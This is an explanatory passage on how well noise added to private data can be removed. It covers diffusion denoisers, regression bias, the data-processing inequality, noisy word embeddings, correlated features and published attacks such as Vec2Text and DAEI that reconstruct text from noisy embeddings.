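Diffusion models later made better denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put one in front of a classifier that gets 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures right. With voting, the classifier's accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1. They also tested two classifiers on single noisy copies of CIFAR-10 pictures, which are closer to what a receiver of private data would have. One was a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and the other was a vision transformer (ViT) first trained on a much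 larger collection.

| Classifier and denoiser | Clean pictures | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, denoised in one step | 95.2% | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet, denoised in many steps | 95.2% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT, denoised in one step | 97.9% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT, denoised in many steps | 97.9% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The many-step method in the table uses no random numbers, so its output depends only on the noisy picture and cannot contain more information about the original than that picture does. The 18 points it adds for the Wide-ResNet at σ = 1 therefore come from reducing the mismatch between the pictures and the classifier. The ViT, which copes better with imperfectly cleaned pictures, gains only 3 points. Both classifiers end at about 54%, but a receiver could do better. At σ = 0.5, further training of the ViT on denoised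 pictures raised its accuracy with voting from 77.0% to 81.5%.

Diffusion models usually add fresh noise at every step. Carlini and colleagues found that this produced sharper pictures than one-step denoising, but classifiers recognised them less often because the process also invented details. The denoiser also has to suit the noise level. At σ = 0.5, the ViT reached 16% accuracy with a denoiser trained only at σ = 0.25 and 72% with one trained on a wide range of levels.

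More recent work has looked at what denoising leaves behind. If the denoiser estimates the noise as n̂ and subtracts it, the result is

y − n̂ = x + (n − n̂)

so the classifier receives the clean picture plus the denoiser's mistake. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise draws whose leftovers most misled the classifier and trained it on those. On ImageNet, with voting, this raised accuracy from 73% to 79% at σ = 0.5 and from 59% to 68% at σ = 1. Training on ordinary denoised pictures had already reached 76% and 67%. Each figure comes from only 100 pictures and could be off by four or five points by chance, so the advantage of searching for hard cases is uncertain. The evidence that retraining helps at σ = 1 is stronger.

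Larger models do not avoid the loss either. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on clean pictures and on pictures that had strong noise added and were then denoised in one step. Classification accuracy fell by 14 to 15 points at every size, from 97.5% to 83.5% for the largest. Weak noise had almost no effect. Performance fell more on tasks that depend on more detail. For the largest model, the score for finding pictures of the same building fell by a quarter, and the error in estimating distances in a room rose by 57%. In one case the denoiser removed a boat, the main object in the picture, and the model could no longer mark where it was. The comparison does not separate the two kinds of loss, because the models had not been retrained on denoised pictures.

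### Training on noisy inputs

The effect of adding noise to training records depends on what the model has to learn. In the running example, noise spreads both classes equally, so the best dividing line stays at zero. With enough noisy records, a learner will find that line and classify clean inputs with the full 84.1% accuracy. In this case, noise only increases the amount of data needed, as it did in Warner's survey.

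Estimating how strongly one quantity depends on another is harder. Suppose a target t equals βx plus an unrelated error, and the learner fits a straight line to predict t from y = x + n. The fitted slope is the covariance of y and t divided by the variance of y. Because the noise is unrelated to t, it leaves the covariance at β·var(x), but it raises the variance from var(x) to var(x) + σ². With plenty of data, the learner therefore gets

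slope = β × var(x)/(var(x) + σ²)

Noise in x spreads the points out horizontally, which flattens the line fitted through them. In the running example, x has variance 2 across everyone, 1 from the class and 1 from the deviation. If the true slope is 3, the learner finds a slope of 2 when σ = 1, 1 when σ = 2 and about 0.55 when σ = 3.

More records reduce the scatter of the estimate but not this bias. With a hundred times as many records, the estimate at σ = 1 scatters a tenth as much, but still around 2 instead of 3. A learner who knows σ can correct the bias by measuring the variance of y and subtracting σ² to get the variance of x. At σ = 1 that gives 3 − 1 = 2, so multiplying the fitted slope by 3/2 restores 3. The correction multiplies the scatter by the same factor, which is 1.5 at σ = 1 and 5.5 at σ = 3, so the learner needs more data.

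Whether to correct the slope depends on the inputs the model will later be used on. For new inputs that carry the same noise, the flattened slope is the best one. At σ = 1, if t depends only on x, a slope of 2 gives an average squared error of 6, compared with 9 for the true slope of 3. For clean inputs, the slope of 2 has an error of 2, and the true slope has none. Using a model trained on noisy data on clean inputs is mismatch in the other direction. Agrawal and Srikant's users did this when they ran a tree trained on noisy records against their own clean ones, which is one reason the company had to reconstruct the original distribution first.

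Moderate noise in training images can lower accuracy only slightly. Zhang, He and Lee (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation*, trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 after adding Gaussian noise to a random third of the pixels in each protected picture, with σ = 75 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell by 2% when they protected half the pictures and by 5% when they protected all of them. The other two thirds of the pixels had no noise, which limits both the accuracy loss and the protection. Their evidence of privacy in this test was that the pictures an attacker extracted from the model looked unrecognisable, but they didn't test whether a denoiser could clean them up.

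### Can noise improve a model?

A little noise during training sometimes makes a model better. Consider a program that trains a model to predict t as w·x and adds a fresh noise draw to x each time it shows the model a record. Averaged over the draws, the squared error is

error on clean inputs + σ²w²

The added term penalises large weights, so the program produces a smaller w. This is a form of regularisation, which restricts a model so that it does not fit random quirks of its training data. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that small input noise has approximately this effect in neural networks too.

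Shrinking a weight helps when the estimate is unreliable. Suppose the true slope is 0.5, and a small dataset gives estimates that are right on average but have variance 1, so their average squared error is also 1. Noise with σ² equal to the variance of x roughly halves the estimate, which adds some bias but cuts the error to 0.31. With enough data to reduce the variance of the estimates to 0.01, halving would instead raise the error from 0.01 to 0.065. Privacy noise is also less useful than noise added for regularisation, because the person sends only one noisy copy of each record and a flexible model can learn the noise in that copy.

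In *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms*, Sakata and Tanzawa (2026) worked out when noise helps in the LASSO, a form of linear regression. The LASSO penalises the total size of the coefficients, with a strength λ, and sets many of them to exactly zero. The paper's main example estimates 1,000 coefficients from 500 records, and about a tenth of the true coefficients are nonzero.

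The study compared two places to add the noise. Adding it to the finished coefficients always raises the prediction error, by exactly the noise variance in the setting studied. If a random term is instead added to the function that the training program minimises, the error can first fall and then rise as the noise grows. This happens when the penalty strength λ is large, for example 1 or 1.5, because such a strong penalty removes coefficients that the model needs and shrinks the rest too much. The random term pushes some of the removed coefficients back above the threshold, which partly offsets the excessive penalty. When λ is small, the model has enough freedom to fit the noise, and its error can become very large.

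Too much noise of this kind makes the model unstable. The ratio of the error on new data to the error on the training data depends on how many coefficients are nonzero. With 500 records, the ratio is 4 when 250 coefficients are nonzero and 25 when 400 are. When the number is near 500, small changes in the data change the model a lot. The model then also reveals more about each record, so beyond a certain point more noise worsens both accuracy and privacy.

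Sakata and Tanzawa plot prediction error against leakage, which they measure by how much replacing one record changes the distribution of the published coefficients. They call the noise level whose point is closest to zero on both axes "optimal", though it doesn't give the lowest prediction error. Measuring leakage in different units would move the closest point, and so the choice of level. At the "optimal" level and with a large λ, the random term gave a lower prediction error than training without noise, but an organisation that set λ too high could probably get much of the same improvement by lowering it. Adding noise to the finished coefficients leaked less at every λ. The analysis covers typical random data, not the worst case.

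The limits on accuracy calculated earlier still hold, because they apply to the best possible rule for noisy inputs, while regularisation improves a model that falls short of the best rule. In the running example, a poorly trained classifier might get 65% of clean inputs right and rise to 70% after training with noise, still well below the best rule's 84.1%. But if the inputs it must classify carry noise with σ = 1, no training method can take it above 76.0%.

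## Why can the receiver not subtract the noise?

The receiver cannot subtract the noise because it does not have the draw n. The device drew n, added it to x and sent only the sum y. If the receiver had n, it could subtract it from y to recover the clean x, and accuracy in the running example would rise from 76.0% back to 84.1%.

Suppose the receiver holds y = 0.7 and knows that σ = 1. Perhaps x was 1.6 and n was −0.9, as in the earlier example. But x could also have been 0.7 with n = 0, or −0.5 with n = 1.2. The receiver has one equation, x + n = 0.7, with two unknowns, so every possible x has an n that fits. Knowing σ makes some pairs more probable than others, since a draw of 1.2 is fairly common and a draw of 5 is very rare, but it rules none of them out, because noise drawn from a bell curve can take any value.

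The sender can undo the change if it keeps a record. *DP-MIND* (2026) describes a system that alters words in a private document before sending it to an outside language model, and keeps a list of the replacements on the user's side. The user's side then uses the list to restore the original words in the model's answer. The model's operator never gets the list. A sender can also arrange for one chosen receiver to remove the noise, for instance with a shared key. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels with Learnable Differential Privacy* (2025) calls ordinary privacy noise "inherently non-invertible" for the receiver, and instead trains a neural network to produce noise that a partner network can remove.

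### Processing cannot add information

A receiver without the draw can still run y through any program it likes, including a denoiser trained on millions of examples. A theorem called the data-processing inequality covers all such programs at once. If z is anything the receiver computes from y alone, then

I(x; z) ≤ I(x; y)

where I is the mutual information. However clever the program, its output carries no more bits about x than y did.

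Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves this by counting the information in y and z together in two ways. What two quantities reveal jointly is what one of them reveals, plus what the other adds for someone who already has the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar,

I(x; y, z) = I(x; y) + I(x; z | y)

I(x; y, z) = I(x; z) + I(x; y | z)

Anyone who has y can compute z, so z adds no information about x and I(x; z | y) is zero. The two lines then give I(x; y) = I(x; z) + I(x; y | z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(x; z) cannot exceed I(x; y). The proof also works for a program that uses its own random numbers, because those numbers are independent of x.

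The limit applies only when the receiver works from y alone. If the receiver gets a second noisy copy of x, or learns something about n, it has new evidence and the limit changes.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy: no processing of the input can make the best possible classifier more accurate. Engineers still often denoise pictures before classifying them, partly because of the mismatch described earlier, but Turgeman and Tirer found that denoising can help even without mismatch. They added the same level of noise to the training and test pictures of CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.25 or 0.4) and trained a denoiser on 15,000 other, clean pictures. A classifier trained on the denoised pictures made fewer errors than one trained on the noisy pictures. As the number of labelled pictures increased, this advantage grew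 and then shrank.

This does not contradict the theorem. A classifier trained on few examples has not found the best rule, and the 15,000 clean pictures help by showing what pictures generally look like, though they contain nothing about the particular picture behind y. With unlimited labelled data, the classifier would find the best rule without denoising, and the advantage would vanish. Denoising can therefore bring a receiver closer to the 76.0% ceiling in the running example, but not above it.

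### The best estimate is a shrunken one

As with d earlier, the receiver's best estimate of x is a probability-weighted average of the possible values:

estimate of x = [y + σ² tanh(y/(1 + σ²))]/(1 + σ²)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Here it gives the probability of the +1 class minus the probability of the −1 class. At σ = 1 and y = 0.7, this difference is 0.34 and the estimate of x is 0.52.

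The receiver has moved its estimate from 0.7 to 0.52, towards zero, the average over all people. This was the wrong direction, because x was 1.6. An estimate of 0.52 implies that the noise was +0.18, but the device had drawn −0.9. Over many people, though, shrinking lowers the average squared error from 1 to about 0.66.

Using the estimate does not improve the classification. Both terms in the square brackets have the same sign as y, so the estimate is positive exactly when y is positive. A receiver therefore guesses the same class for every person whether it uses the estimate or y, and its accuracy stays at 76.0% for σ = 1.

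Knowing σ lets the receiver do more than this with data on many people, because subtracting σ² from the variance of y gives the variance of x, as in the slope correction earlier. The mean is even easier to recover. Over 10,000 people, the noise draws average to within about 0.01 of zero, so the mean of the noisy values is almost the mean of the clean ones.

The receiver cannot subtract the noise from a single person's value y, because knowing the noise variance does not reveal the particular draw in y, which may be positive or negative. *Enabling Multi-level Trust in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2011) assumes an attacker who knows the average and variance of the data as well as the variance of the noise. If the data have variance 1, the attacker's best linear estimate still has the error σ²/(1 + σ²) derived earlier for the deviation d. That error already assumes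 that the attacker has used σ to shrink y toward the average by the right amount.

### Why a clean-looking picture can be wrong

A photo denoiser chooses a picture that fits the noisy image y and looks like the pictures it learned from. The result can look as if someone had subtracted the noise, but where the noise has hidden a detail, the detail in the output comes from the prior learned from those pictures.

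The most accurate estimate often does not look real, because it averages over the possible inputs. In the running example, the deviations d have variance 1, but the receiver shrinks its estimate of each one, so the best estimates at σ = 1 have variance only 0.5. In a picture, the averaging shows up as blur. A program that aims for realistic output has to restore the missing variation, for instance by picking one of the possible inputs at random.

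*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) includes an example equivalent to estimating d, in which perfectly realistic estimates have twice the smallest possible error. At σ = 1 the error is therefore 1.0 instead of 0.5, the same as answering zero for everyone. At σ = 3 it is 1.8, worse than answering zero. The paper also proves that, for any kind of data, perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty that the noise leaves, measured by the entropy of the error.

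*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot from the restored picture alone, from plausible details that disagree with the original. Finding these wrong details requires comparing the picture with the original, which the receiver of a private release does not have.

Better models do not remove the problem. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) show that the measurement can cause invented details. If two realistic inputs differ in a small detail that barely affects y, a program that very accurately restores the input with the detail will tend to add the same detail when the true input lacks it. They cite a study in which an AI system reconstructed images from faster MRI scans. Image quality was unchanged or better in 95.7% of the sequences,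 yet 84.8% contained new artefacts. Some resembled signs of disease, but other scans of the same patients confirmed that there were no lesions. These scans had missing measurements rather than added privacy noise, but the receiver's position is similar because in both cases the data do not determine the details.

A sharp face recovered from a noisy photograph is therefore weak evidence that the privacy noise failed. Coarse features such as pose or hair colour may be right because they survived the noise, but the finer features may not match any real person.

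### When rounding recovers the input

So far, x could take any value. Suppose instead that x can only be +1 or −1 and the receiver knows this. The receiver can then round y to the nearer of the two. Rounding fails only if the noise pushes y across zero, which has probability Φ(−1/σ). This practically never happens at σ = 0.1. The error rate is 2.3% at σ = 0.5, 15.9% at σ = 1 and 36.9% at σ = 3.

When x is equally likely to be +1 or −1, Guo and colleagues give the best estimate of x from y = x + n as tanh(y/σ²). If y = 0.7, the estimate is 0.60 at σ = 1, 0.99 at σ = 0.5, and indistinguishable from 1 at σ = 0.1. At low noise the estimate moves towards the nearest possible input instead of shrinking towards zero, which is not a possible input.

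The data-processing inequality still holds when the receiver rounds y. An x that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 contains one bit of information. At σ = 0.1, y holds practically the whole bit, so rounding does not need to create any information. At σ = 1, y holds slightly less than half a bit. *Quantum information theory* explains that a receiver can reconstruct an input every time only if the noisy version holds all of the input's information.

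How well a receiver can undo the noise therefore depends on how far apart the possible inputs are relative to σ. For two equally likely inputs, the receiver's best guess is wrong with probability Φ(−gap/(2σ)), where the gap is the distance between them. Inputs of +10 and −10 at σ = 1 are as easy to tell apart as +1 and −1 at σ = 0.1. The possible values of the deviation d in the running example have no gaps between them, so rounding cannot help an attacker there.

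Small differences between possible inputs add up when the input is a long list of numbers. Suppose two possible lists differ by 1 in each of 100 entries, and the noise has σ = 1. Rounding a single noisy entry to the nearer of its two possible values gives the wrong answer 31% of the time. But the distance between the lists is 10, the square root of 100, so a receiver who compares whole lists picks the wrong one only about once in 3.5 million releases. If the input must be one of a few widely separated lists, noise that obscures each number may do almost nothing to hide which list it was.

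### Words as a finite list

A language has a finite vocabulary, and each word's embedding is a list of perhaps 300 numbers. A common way to protect text is to add noise to each word's embedding and then output the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. This last step is rounding, and an attacker who received the noisy embedding could do it too.

Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out when the original word is still the closest one after noise is added to its vector. This happens if, for every other word, the part of the noise that points towards that word is shorter than half the distance to it. In a space of many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. With 300 dimensions, typically only about 6% of the noise's length points towards a particular neighbour. The noise can therefore be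 several times longer than the distance to the nearest other word and still leave the original word closest.

Asghar and colleagues compare adding noise to a word's embedding and returning the nearest word with hiding which US state a person lives in by moving their location at random and reporting the nearest state. A resident of Kansas may end up in a neighbouring state. A resident of Hawaii lands in the Pacific Ocean, and the nearest state is still Hawaii. They show that in embeddings with many dimensions, most words are isolated like Hawaii. In a test on 5,000 words, the method seldom returned a similar word. At almost every noise level, it returned either the original word or one outside the original's 100 nearest neighbours.

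In one example from Asghar and colleagues, the noise turned a patient's surname, Gonzalez, into Carvalho and the word "depression" into "evanston", but left "maria", "patient", "clinic" and "diagnosed" unchanged. When they asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it produced a fluent account of a woman diagnosed in Evanston who was receiving cognitive therapy, which the original text had not mentioned. ChatGPT filled the gaps from its prior, much as an image denoiser does.

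Other tests also found that some words survived the noise. In *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (2023), the nearest word to "police" after the noise was still "police", and the same was true of "fbi". *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021) passed each word through the noise 1,000 times. At one setting, "emotions" stayed the same 14% of the time and turned into 825 different words across the trials. The most frequent included "emotion" and "moods", so even a changed word could reveal much of the original meaning. This result differs from what Asghar and colleagues saw, perhaps because the two studies used different embeddings. In both studies, weaker noise left more words unchanged.

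### Noise with edges

Gaussian noise has no largest possible value, so no release can rule out any x. Suppose instead that the noise is bounded: the device draws n uniformly from −1.5 to 1.5, and x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A release above 0.5 can only have come from +1, and one below −0.5 only from −1. Two thirds of releases fall in these ranges and so reveal x. The other third reveal nothing, because both inputs produce them equally often.

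The bounded noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. The receiver guesses correctly 83.3% of the time with it, compared with 87.6% with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. The bounded noise therefore protects better on average, but it gives two thirds of the people no protection, while Gaussian noise leaves the receiver some doubt about everyone.

Bounded noise can also reveal information about x when x can take any value in a range. If no salary is below zero and the noise is always between −10,000 and 10,000, a release of −9,000 means that the salary is at most 1,000, and a release of −10,000 means that it is exactly zero.

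Iagaru and colleagues call all the realistic inputs that could have produced a given measurement the "feasible set". If the noise is at most 1.5 in either direction, no two inputs in the set can be more than 3 apart. They prove that if a program's output is always realistic and consistent with the measurement y, it can contain no invented detail larger than the width of the widest feasible set. This limit reassures the receiver, but an attacker can also use it to work out how far its estimate can be from the true input. Gaussian noise has no limit, so the feasible set contains every realistic input, and an attacker can only estimate how probable each one is.

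### One noise level for every receiver

A receiver can always make its copy noisier. If it adds fresh Gaussian noise with variance 3 to a release at σ = 1, the total noise variance is 4, and the result is statistically the same as a release at σ = 2. No receiver can go from σ = 2 back to σ = 1. An attacker who knows the person's class gets 0.50 bits about d from the release at σ = 1 but 0.16 bits from the one at σ = 2, and processing the noisier release cannot add the missing information.

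A sender who publishes a single copy therefore has to choose σ based on the least trusted person who might receive it. Suppose a doctor and an advertiser both receive the feature in the running example. If the sender chooses σ = 3 to keep the advertiser from learning d, the doctor also classifies only 62.4% of people correctly. The sender might have been willing to let the doctor reach 76.0%, but the doctor cannot recover that accuracy from the published copy. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for a business that wants to give its own analysts better data than the public.

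The sender still has x and can make a second copy with less noise for the doctor. The two receivers may pool their copies, so it matters how the sender draws the second noise. In Li and colleagues' example, the data have variance 1, and the noise has variance 1 in Alice's copy and 4 in Bob's. Alice's error is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.8. If the sender drew the two noises independently, Alice and Bob can combine their copies and reduce the error to 0.44, which is lower than the sender intended for either of them.

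Reusing the same noise draw at a different scale is far worse, because two receivers can combine their results to recover x exactly. Suppose x = 1.6, Bob's noise is −1.8 and Alice's is half that, −0.9. Bob then receives −0.2 and Alice receives 0.7. Doubling Alice's number and subtracting Bob's gives 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. The same calculation works for any x.

The safe method is to build Bob's copy by adding independent noise with variance 3 to Alice's. Alice's copy then already contains everything Bob's reveals about x, so pooling the two copies leaves the error at 0.5. If Bob's copy went out first, the sender can make Alice's noise by adding a fresh draw with variance 0.75 to a quarter of Bob's noise. The sender finds Bob's noise by subtracting x from the number Bob received.

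Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy*, apply the idea to a data owner who later wants to relax the protection, for example because a buyer has paid for better data or a virus is spreading. Under the usual rule, the privacy budgets ε of separate releases add up, so an independent second release could use only the part of the total budget that the first had not used. Their method draws noise from a different distribution, the Laplace distribution, and makes the second draw depend on the first. The new copy is as accurate as if the first had never been released, and the two together have the same privacy guarantee as the new one alone. Only someone who holds x can produce the new copy.

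## When can an attacker remove much of the noise anyway?

An attacker can remove much of the noise when it has more information than one noisy number and the value of σ. It may have several releases of the same input, two inputs that share a noise draw, many features that largely repeat one another, or a good model of what inputs usually look like. In all these cases, the same noise level protects less than the figures for a single number suggest.

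### Many releases of the same input

An attacker can average repeated releases of the same x if each has fresh noise. The average of m independent draws has variance σ²/m, so m releases at σ give the attacker as much information as one release at σ/√m. At σ = 3, an attacker who knows the person's class has a reconstruction error of 0.9 on the deviation d after one release, 0.5 after nine and 0.08 after a hundred. To keep the error at 0.9 over a hundred releases, the device would have to raise σ from 3 to 30. A receiver who got only one of those releases would classify 51.3% of people correctly, barely better than guessing.

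Repeated releases also let an attacker estimate σ, even if the sender keeps it secret. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* that ten noisy copies of one 768-number embedding are enough to estimate σ with a standard error of about 0.85%.

The usual defence is to store one noisy answer and resend it, as Agrawal and Srikant's users did. Similarly, in RAPPOR, Google's system for collecting statistics from the Chrome browser, the browser stored one noisy version of each answer and derived every report from it, so no number of reports could reveal more than the stored version. RAPPOR also added fresh noise to each report, because an identical answer every time would have let a server recognise the browser.

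Storing the answer works only if the input stays the same. A bathroom scale that reports a person's weight every day with noise of σ = 5 kg measures a slightly different weight each day, so it draws new noise each time. If the weight hardly changes over a month, the average of 30 reports is typically off by about 0.9 kg.

*Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations* (Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem for a server that repeatedly publishes noisy counts of how many people are at each place. Changing one person's location changes two counts, and the server adds enough noise to cover both under a privacy budget of ε. If the attacker knows that everyone at place 4 goes on to place 5, the change can also affect two counts in the next release, and the same noise guarantees only 2ε. Later releases can therefore increase what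 an attacker learns about an earlier moment. Doubling the noise restores the guarantee, but it reduces accuracy more than necessary if people at place 4 go on to place 5 only one time in ten. Cao and colleagues instead calculate how fast the leakage grows for a given pattern of movement, and find that it sometimes levels off.

### One noise draw for two inputs

Suppose the device draws n = −0.9 once and adds it to one person's 1.6 and another's 0.4, releasing 0.7 and −0.5. The difference between the releases is 1.2, exactly the difference between the inputs, because the shared noise cancels at any noise level. The same happens when two embeddings share a noise vector. If the device had drawn noise of variance σ² separately for each person, the difference would carry noise with variance 2σ².

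An attacker who knows one of the inputs, perhaps because it is the attacker's own, can subtract it from its release to get n, then subtract n from every other release to get every other input. An attacker who knows none of the inputs can average the releases. If the device adds the same n to the values of all 10,000 people in the running example, their true values average to within about 0.014 of zero, so the average release is almost exactly n. Including more people weakens the protection, and raising σ does not help.

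### Features that repeat one another

A single release can also contain repetition. If 25 features are copies of one value, each with its own noise draw, averaging them cuts the effective σ to a fifth, just as averaging 25 separate releases would. Real features are rarely exact copies, but many are correlated, such as a person's height and shoe size or the brightness of neighbouring pixels.

To see how much partial correlation helps an attacker, suppose that 25 features each follow a bell curve with variance 1 and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The direction in which all 25 rise and fall together then has variance 1 + 24ρ, and each of the other 24 directions has variance 1 − ρ. The noise has variance σ² in every direction. The best attacker shrinks its estimate in each direction separately, which gives an average reconstruction error of

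(1/25) × [ (1 + 24ρ)σ²/(1 + 24ρ + σ²) + 24 × (1 − ρ)σ²/(1 − ρ + σ²) ]

| Correlation between features | Error at σ = 1 | Error at σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 1 (copies) | 0.04 | 0.26 |

If the features have a correlation of 0.9, the attacker's error at σ = 3 is 0.35. An engineer who chose that σ by looking at one feature at a time would expect the attacker's error to be 0.9.

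Researchers noticed this soon after Agrawal and Srikant proposed adding noise to database records. In 2003, Kargupta, Datta and colleagues, in *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques*, showed how to filter the noise out of a whole table of records. Their attacker knows σ and starts by measuring how the noisy records vary in each direction. Because the noise is unrelated to the data, the variance in each direction is roughly the variance of the data plus that of the noise. Random-matrix theory then predicts how pure noise would look. With N records of k features, its variances should lie between

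σ²(1 − √(k/N))² and σ²(1 + √(k/N))²

One of the test tables had 300 records of 35 features, so noise alone would produce variances between about 0.43σ² and 1.80σ², depending on the direction. The attacker treats any direction with variance above that range as data, keeps the part of each record that lies in those directions, and discards the rest. If the data occupied only 3 of the 35 directions, this would remove 32/35 of the noise variance and cut the noise's effective standard deviation from σ to about 0.29σ.

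In that table, each feature followed a simple pattern such as a sine or triangular wave. At an SNR of about 1.5, the filtered values closely followed the true sine wave, although the noisy values were scattered widely around it. The filter also recovered much of the waveform of a real audio recording at an SNR of about 1.3. The method needs data that vary mostly in a few directions, which Kargupta and colleagues consider true of many real signals. It cannot separate the data from the noise when the features are independent and have equal variance.

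Huang, Du and Chen (2005), in *Deriving private information from randomized data*, identified correlation between attributes as the main reason such attacks work. They built two attacks. One keeps the main directions of variation, much like the spectral filter, and the other computes a Bayesian estimate of the original values. Both reconstructed the data more accurately when the correlations were higher.

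They also proposed a defence that gives the noise correlations similar to those of the data. Both attacks became less accurate as the similarity increased. In the 25-feature example, if the noise has exactly the same correlations as the data, the SNR is the same in every direction, so the attacker can't use the correlations to reduce the noise. At σ = 3, the error then returns to 0.9 for every row of the table. The receiver can't use the correlations to reduce the noise either. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging the 25 features leaves a noise variance of 0.36 if the noise is independent but 8.1 if it has the same correlations as the data. Later designs try to avoid that loss by shaping the noise around the receiver's task.

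The other defence is to add more noise. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009) concluded from these findings in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* that attackers can recover records too well unless the noise variance is large, but that a large variance makes the original distribution harder to estimate.

### Text from noisy embeddings

The spectral filter finds only linear patterns in a table. A neural network can learn much more complicated ones, such as which lists of numbers an embedding model produces from real sentences. This matters for text search, where companies store an embedding of each document or message and compare it with the embedding of a query.

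In 2023, John Morris and colleagues published Vec2Text, a program that rebuilds a short text from its embedding. One network, the inverter, writes a first guess. Another, the corrector, revises the text over several rounds, each time comparing its embedding with the target embedding. According to Wang and colleagues, Morris's team also found that adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 severely degraded the recovered text but barely affected the embeddings' usefulness for later tasks such as retrieval. Other researchers adopted the same noise level.

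Wang and colleagues tested whether that defence survives an attacker who expects the noise. Their attacker knows nothing about the embedding model's internals, but it can send its own texts to the service and receive their noisy embeddings. It knows that the noise is Gaussian, and it knows or estimates σ. It sees one noisy embedding of each protected text and never uses a clean embedding. This setting is fairly hard on the attacker, because in practice it could average repeated replies to its own queries to get nearly clean training examples.

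Noise hurts Vec2Text because it affects both the target embedding and the embedding of each guess. In an embedding of 768 numbers, noise with σ = 0.01 moves the target a distance of about 0.28. When the corrector asks the service to embed its guess, the service adds a new noise draw to the reply. The difference between target and guess then contains two draws, with a combined length of about 0.39, so the corrector keeps revising even a perfect guess to match noise.

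The solution is to denoise both embeddings first. A denoiser normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean examples, but this attacker has no clean ones. Wang and colleagues use a result by the statistician Charles Stein, which is easiest to see for a single number. Let z be the clean value, y = z + n the release and h(y) the denoiser's output. Then

average of (h(y) − z)² = average of [ (h(y) − y)² + 2σ² × (slope of h at y) − σ² ]

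The left side is the error the attacker wants to reduce, and it depends on the clean value. The right side contains only the noisy value, the denoiser and σ, so the attacker can calculate it and train the denoiser to minimize it. The first term penalizes output that is far from the noisy value. The slope term penalizes output that follows every small change in the input, which would reproduce the noise.

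In the running example at σ = 1, an attacker who knows the class sees d + n, whose average square is 2. If the denoiser multiplies its input by a number a, the right side becomes 2(1 − a)² + 2a − 1, which is smallest at a = ½, where it equals 0.5. The attacker has therefore found the halving rule derived earlier, and its error, without seeing any clean d.

The full attack, DAEI, has four stages. The attacker trains the denoiser on noisy embeddings alone, trains an inverter to write text from the denoised embeddings, adjusts the two networks together, and then trains a corrector that receives only denoised embeddings. Wang and colleagues trained on up to 7 million search queries, web passages and Yahoo Answers questions. They attacked two embedding models, GTR-base and GTE-base, and scored recovered texts of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). BLEU measures how many short word sequences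 the recovered text shares with the original, and F1 measures how many single words it shares. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
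| Denoiser, then inverter | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| DAEI | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

All rows except the first are for noise with σ = 0.01. On GTR-base, DAEI raised the BLEU score from 0.19 to 0.49, which is 78% of what Vec2Text achieved without noise. Much of the protection that Morris's team had measured arose because the attacker had not prepared for noisy embeddings. A classifier trained on clean pictures fails on noisy ones for a similar reason.

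The denoiser was not very accurate. It reduced the squared distance to the clean embeddings by 29% on GTR-base and 24% on GTE-base. After joint training, it was slightly worse at restoring clean embeddings, but the recovered text was better. Salman and colleagues had found the same pattern with image denoisers tuned to preserve a classifier's answer.

Raising σ modestly did not stop the attack. Wang and colleagues trained DAEI at σ = 0.01 and tested it, without retraining, on noisier embeddings from GTR-base. BLEU was 0.46 at σ = 0.015. At σ = 0.02, where the noise variance was four times that used in training, BLEU was 0.40 and F1 was still 0.72. The attack would therefore also work if the sender varied σ a little between releases.

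DAEI also worked on kinds of text not in the training data, though unevenly. Its BLEU score was 0.72 on a set of toxic prompts, 0.51 on requests for Python code, 0.49 on medical exam questions and 0.35 on claims about climate change. Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings scored between 0.14 and 0.21 on these four sets. On news articles, DAEI scored only 0.08, but even Vec2Text without noise scored only 0.10, probably because the articles were about twice as long as the other texts and the output stopped at 32 tokens.

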